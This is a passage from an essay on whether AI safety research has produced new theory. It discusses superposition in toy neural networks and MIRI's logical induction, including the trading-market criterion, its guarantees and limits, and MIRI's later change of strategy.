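Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but a network might represent something real that people don't yet understand. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. The problem doesn't arise in the toy model, because the researchers choose the features, but in a language model the lack of a satisfactory definition makes claims about the number of features hard to test.

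Some features may not be single directions. A network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, which takes two dimensions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend entirely on the linear representation hypothesis. If that hypothesis failed, the measured scaling exponents could stay the same, but superposition would be a less convincing explanation for them.

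### New theory from an interpretability problem

Much of Elhage and colleagues' interest in superposition was practical, because they wanted to make reliable claims about the safety of AI systems, but they were also curious about the toy models themselves. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain scaling, though they hoped that this would lead to better training methods. Similarly, physicists whose aims differed from Carnot's developed his theory further.

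The account of superposition is a theory because it explains when a network will drop features, separate them or let them overlap. It covers a class of toy networks, and the evidence for those is good. Its extension to scaling is also a theory, but there is only moderate evidence that it applies to real language models.

Both results went beyond existing theory, although they drew heavily on it. Compressed sensing provided the link between sparsity and the number of dimensions, and Welch's bound was half a century old. A specialist could have calculated the overlaps by known methods. But that mathematics did not imply that training would produce overlapping directions, or that this overlap could make loss fall as 1/m regardless of the frequencies in the data.

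Superposition is therefore stronger evidence against Bunge's account of substantive theories than singular learning theory is, because singular learning theory existed before safety researchers took it up. How strong the evidence is depends on whether real networks behave like the toy ones. If they don't, safety researchers will have produced a new theory that is correct only for toy networks, which nobody needs to make safe.

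## Logical induction and theory built before the systems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted a theory of advanced AI systems before anyone had built such systems, whereas the researchers who studied superposition had small networks to experiment on. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024), MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 until 2017 it concentrated on agent foundations, the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason and decide. One result was logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities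 to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

### Why MIRI wanted a theory of agents

The standard theory of rational choice describes an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and picks the action with the best expected result. It assumes the agent has unlimited computing power and therefore knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It also treats the agent as separate from its world, like a person playing a video game who can't be affected by anything in it. A real AI system has limited computing time, and it runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. It might damage that computer or rewrite its own program, and it has to make predictions about a world much larger than its memory.

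Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, explained MIRI's reasoning with a story about rockets. Suppose a civilisation learns to build rockets by trial and error, without calculus or a theory of gravity. Its engineers might reach space without knowing how to hit the Moon. A theorist could start by asking how fast a cannonball would have to be fired to orbit a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. (Just above the ground, the answer is about 7.9 kilometres per second.) People who can't answer this question are not ready to plan a route to the Moon, even though the engineers might object that nobody launches rockets from cannons.

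Soares's equivalent question for AI was how to program an extremely powerful computer, with money and an automated factory, to reliably make as much diamond as possible. He thought anyone who could do this would have completed a large share of alignment research, because much of the difficulty is in directing a system at any goal at all.

Soares argued that uncertainty about mathematics is a safety problem because people understand it poorly, even if a machine that reasons badly about mathematics seems useless rather than dangerous. If people's best theory describes only agents that know all of logic, they can't use it to justify the conclusion that a real system is aligned. He acknowledged that a better theory might also help people build more capable AI.

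The rocket story rests on the assumption that the researchers have picked the right theory to develop. Soares admitted that people choosing topics in advance may not be able to tell gravitation from the aether, the substance physicists once believed carried light. Newton could also check his theory against measurements of the planets, whereas nobody in 2016 could observe the kind of AI system MIRI was worried about.

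### Why ordinary probability fails for mathematics

A person can be unsure how a coin landed because she didn't see it, or unsure of the 87,653rd digit of π because she hasn't calculated it. She can resolve only the second uncertainty by thinking harder.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to show that probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 7. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is 7, even without calculating it. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

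The usual defence of probability theory, that people who obey its laws avoid Dutch books, has the same weakness. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She is certain to lose 20 cents. But a bookmaker who has calculated a digit of π can also take money from someone who hasn't, so nobody can avoid every Dutch book without knowing all of mathematics. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power.

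### A market in mathematical statements

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day, the reasoner publishes prices and has to buy or sell shares at those prices. A slow theorem prover also adds to a list of established results. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

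The traders are imaginary computer programs. Each day, a trader uses the prices so far to compute what to buy and sell. An efficiently computable trader must do this on day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10. The trader never risks more than $5. After 1,000 days it has made $500, and its profit keeps growing.

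Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it is a theorem that at least one of two statements is true, but neither can be proved on its own. A trader that buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents pays $5 for shares worth at least $10, whichever statement is true.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

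Traders respond to prices that their own trades help set, which could have made the criterion impossible to meet. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy it, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would want to trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 then does neither at some price in between.

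This also suggests how to build a logical inductor. Each day, the algorithm combines the orders of a growing list of traders into the orders of one "supertrader" and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

### A distant digit of π

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to a sequence of digits of π that soon lie too far out to calculate. The first three are the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits, and the position of the fourth is a number far too long to write out. On day n, the reasoner has to assign a probability to the statement that the nth digit in this sequence is a 7.

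Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and no fast method can predict which ones. A trader can't know whether any particular statement is true, but it can make money on average if the price is wrong:

| Price of "this digit is a 7" | What the trader does | Average profit per share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Sells | 20 cents |
| 10 cents | Cannot gain by buying or selling | 0 |
| 5 cents | Buys | 5 cents |

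The trader makes small bets and waits for earlier ones to settle, so a run of bad luck can't ruin it. If the prices stayed at 30 cents, its profits would grow without limit. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents.

The same holds for each of the ten possible values. If their prices added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each and pay out only $1, because the digit has exactly one value. Each price stays near 10 cents until the theorem prover proves the digit's value, and then one goes to $1 and the other nine go to zero.

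The result depends on the digits of π being as unpredictable as they look. That is plausible, but nobody has even proved that 7 makes up a tenth of the digits in the long run.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that for any theorem prover of this kind, some computer program is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues then prove properties that all logical inductors share. For example, the probability a logical inductor assigns to each statement converges over time. If a price moved between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time.

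A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. One can check each case by running the program, but the hundredth case might take a million years. For all large enough n, a logical inductor gives the nth case a high probability by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

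Garrabrant and colleagues had no agreed test of success, which is common in a field that some call pre-paradigmatic, so they listed seventeen properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Logical inductors have twelve of them. They designed the theory to meet only two, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that no efficient trader can exploit them, and the other ten followed from the theory. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning, because one would not expect a definition made to fit the list to yield ten properties from two.

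At least one of the other five properties cannot be achieved. It concerns general claims that can be checked one example at a time, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. No computable method can both become fully consistent in the limit and approach certainty in every such claim that is true as it checks more examples.

The theorem has more serious limits for anyone who wants to use it:

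- It describes what happens eventually, and doesn't say how many days a logical inductor needs to learn a pattern.
- The algorithm uses computing power very inefficiently. The proof needs only that it finds suitable prices at some point, even by trying combinations one after another. With 100 statements priced to the nearest cent, there are more than 10²⁰⁰ combinations.
- A logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about, so it may spend its time on statements that don't matter to any decision.

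Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Where the theory came from and who has used it

Logical induction draws mainly on logic, the philosophy of probability, and complexity theory, which provides the limit on the traders. It draws little on machine learning theory, though Garrabrant and colleagues say their results can be seen as extending a 2012 learning algorithm that also uses a market to bet on events. They describe their approach as similar in style to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which deals with observations rather than mathematical statements.

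Specialists in the subject think highly of the result. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about logic, and builds on it to study claims that nobody could settle. This shows that the theory has been useful to other theorists, but not that it has had much influence beyond them.

The theory has had no evident use in building or checking a real AI system. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm resembles popular methods that combine the predictions of many models, but those methods already worked without it. A developer could perhaps borrow from the theory by looking for an efficiently computable betting strategy that beats a model's stated probabilities. This test could expose bad probabilities, but passing it would not show that the model is a logical inductor, because the criterion covers every such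 strategy over unlimited time.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy alignment research in 2017. By December 2020, Soares had concluded that this newer research had "largely failed". He was not judging logical induction, but MIRI also became less hopeful about its other research. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities, and it now tries to persuade governments and the public to shut down development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

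In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced rapidly, they increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results in time. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

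These reasons are mainly about speed. MIRI did not say the theorems were wrong, and it praised the team's work. But Malo also wrote that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. If a decade of work had taken MIRI several steps along a clear path to safe AI, its leaders would have had more reason to continue, even with little time left.

Some readers of the newsletter disagreed with the decision. One argued that a pause in AI development is useful only if people use the extra time, so an organisation that wants a pause should also support the research the pause is for. A MIRI staff member replied that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations in particular, though he was glad the work existed. Another reader thought theorists should keep such research going so that it would be ready if AI systems became able to help with it.

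### The restart in 2026

Several of the researchers have since resumed the work at Resolution, a new nonprofit whose staff come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the singular learning theory group. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants more confidence that things will go well. It is funding theory and experiments, and plans to automate much of the research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the experiments will not include large training runs.

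In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen argues, much as Soares did ten years earlier, that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen and use this reasoning in their designs, but people who build AI can't yet do so. The team's first projects concern what concepts are, when trust is legitimate, and better foundations for game theory. One member, Abram Demski, had earlier written in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that his main question was when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. He thinks this depends on when one intelligence can trust another, including a later version of itself. Logical induction is relevant because a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones.

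Gillen thinks the planned work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research. He also doesn't know how much AI systems will speed up the team's work.

Resolution is more optimistic about automation, partly because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". A proof is easier to trust than a training method that happened to score well, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right definitions. A computer can't check whether a definition of trust captures what people need from an AI system, so automation may help less there.

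### Whether the work was applied research

Nobody had an advanced AI system in 2016, so one could call logical induction pure mathematics with a practical justification added. The paper partly supports this view. It introduces the problem with the question of how much a new theorem about prime numbers should raise a mathematician's confidence in an older conjecture, and someone with no interest in AI could enjoy the whole paper.

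If the aim decides whether research is applied, however, the system does not have to exist yet. Researchers can work on a vaccine for a virus that has not reached people. In January 2016, eight months before the paper appeared, Soares gave MIRI's practical reason for studying uncertainty about logic, so he did not make it up afterwards to justify the result.

The aim was nevertheless distant. Soares wrote that alignment research at this stage was not meant to solve particular engineering problems, so the OECD would probably classify it as oriented basic research rather than applied research. Stokes would put it in the same category as Pasteur's work, but unlike these researchers, Pasteur could test his ideas on sick animals and spoiled wine.

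The lack of an AI system to study is a bigger problem for testing the theory than for classifying it. The proofs establish that logical inductors exist and reason well in certain ways, but not that anyone will build an AI system that resembles one. Unlike Carnot's limit, which applies to every heat engine, including inefficient ones, the guarantees of logical induction apply only to reasoners that meet its criterion, and nobody has shown that a language model does.

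The result is clearly a theory, since a single criterion explains why a whole class of reasoners must share many properties. It also went beyond existing theory. Good, Hacking and others had described the problem decades earlier, and Demski had published a computable method in 2012 whose probabilities became consistent in the limit, but none of them had a method that provably learned such a wide range of patterns before proofs were available. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, called the result only a partial solution and noted that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

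MIRI wanted a theory of the machines themselves, what Bunge would have called a substantive theory. He expected such theories to come largely from existing science. Logical induction took its tools from existing science, but not its criterion. It is a counterexample to his account only if it turns out to describe machines that people build. Until then, it is a new theory of ideal reasoning that people developed because of a practical worry.
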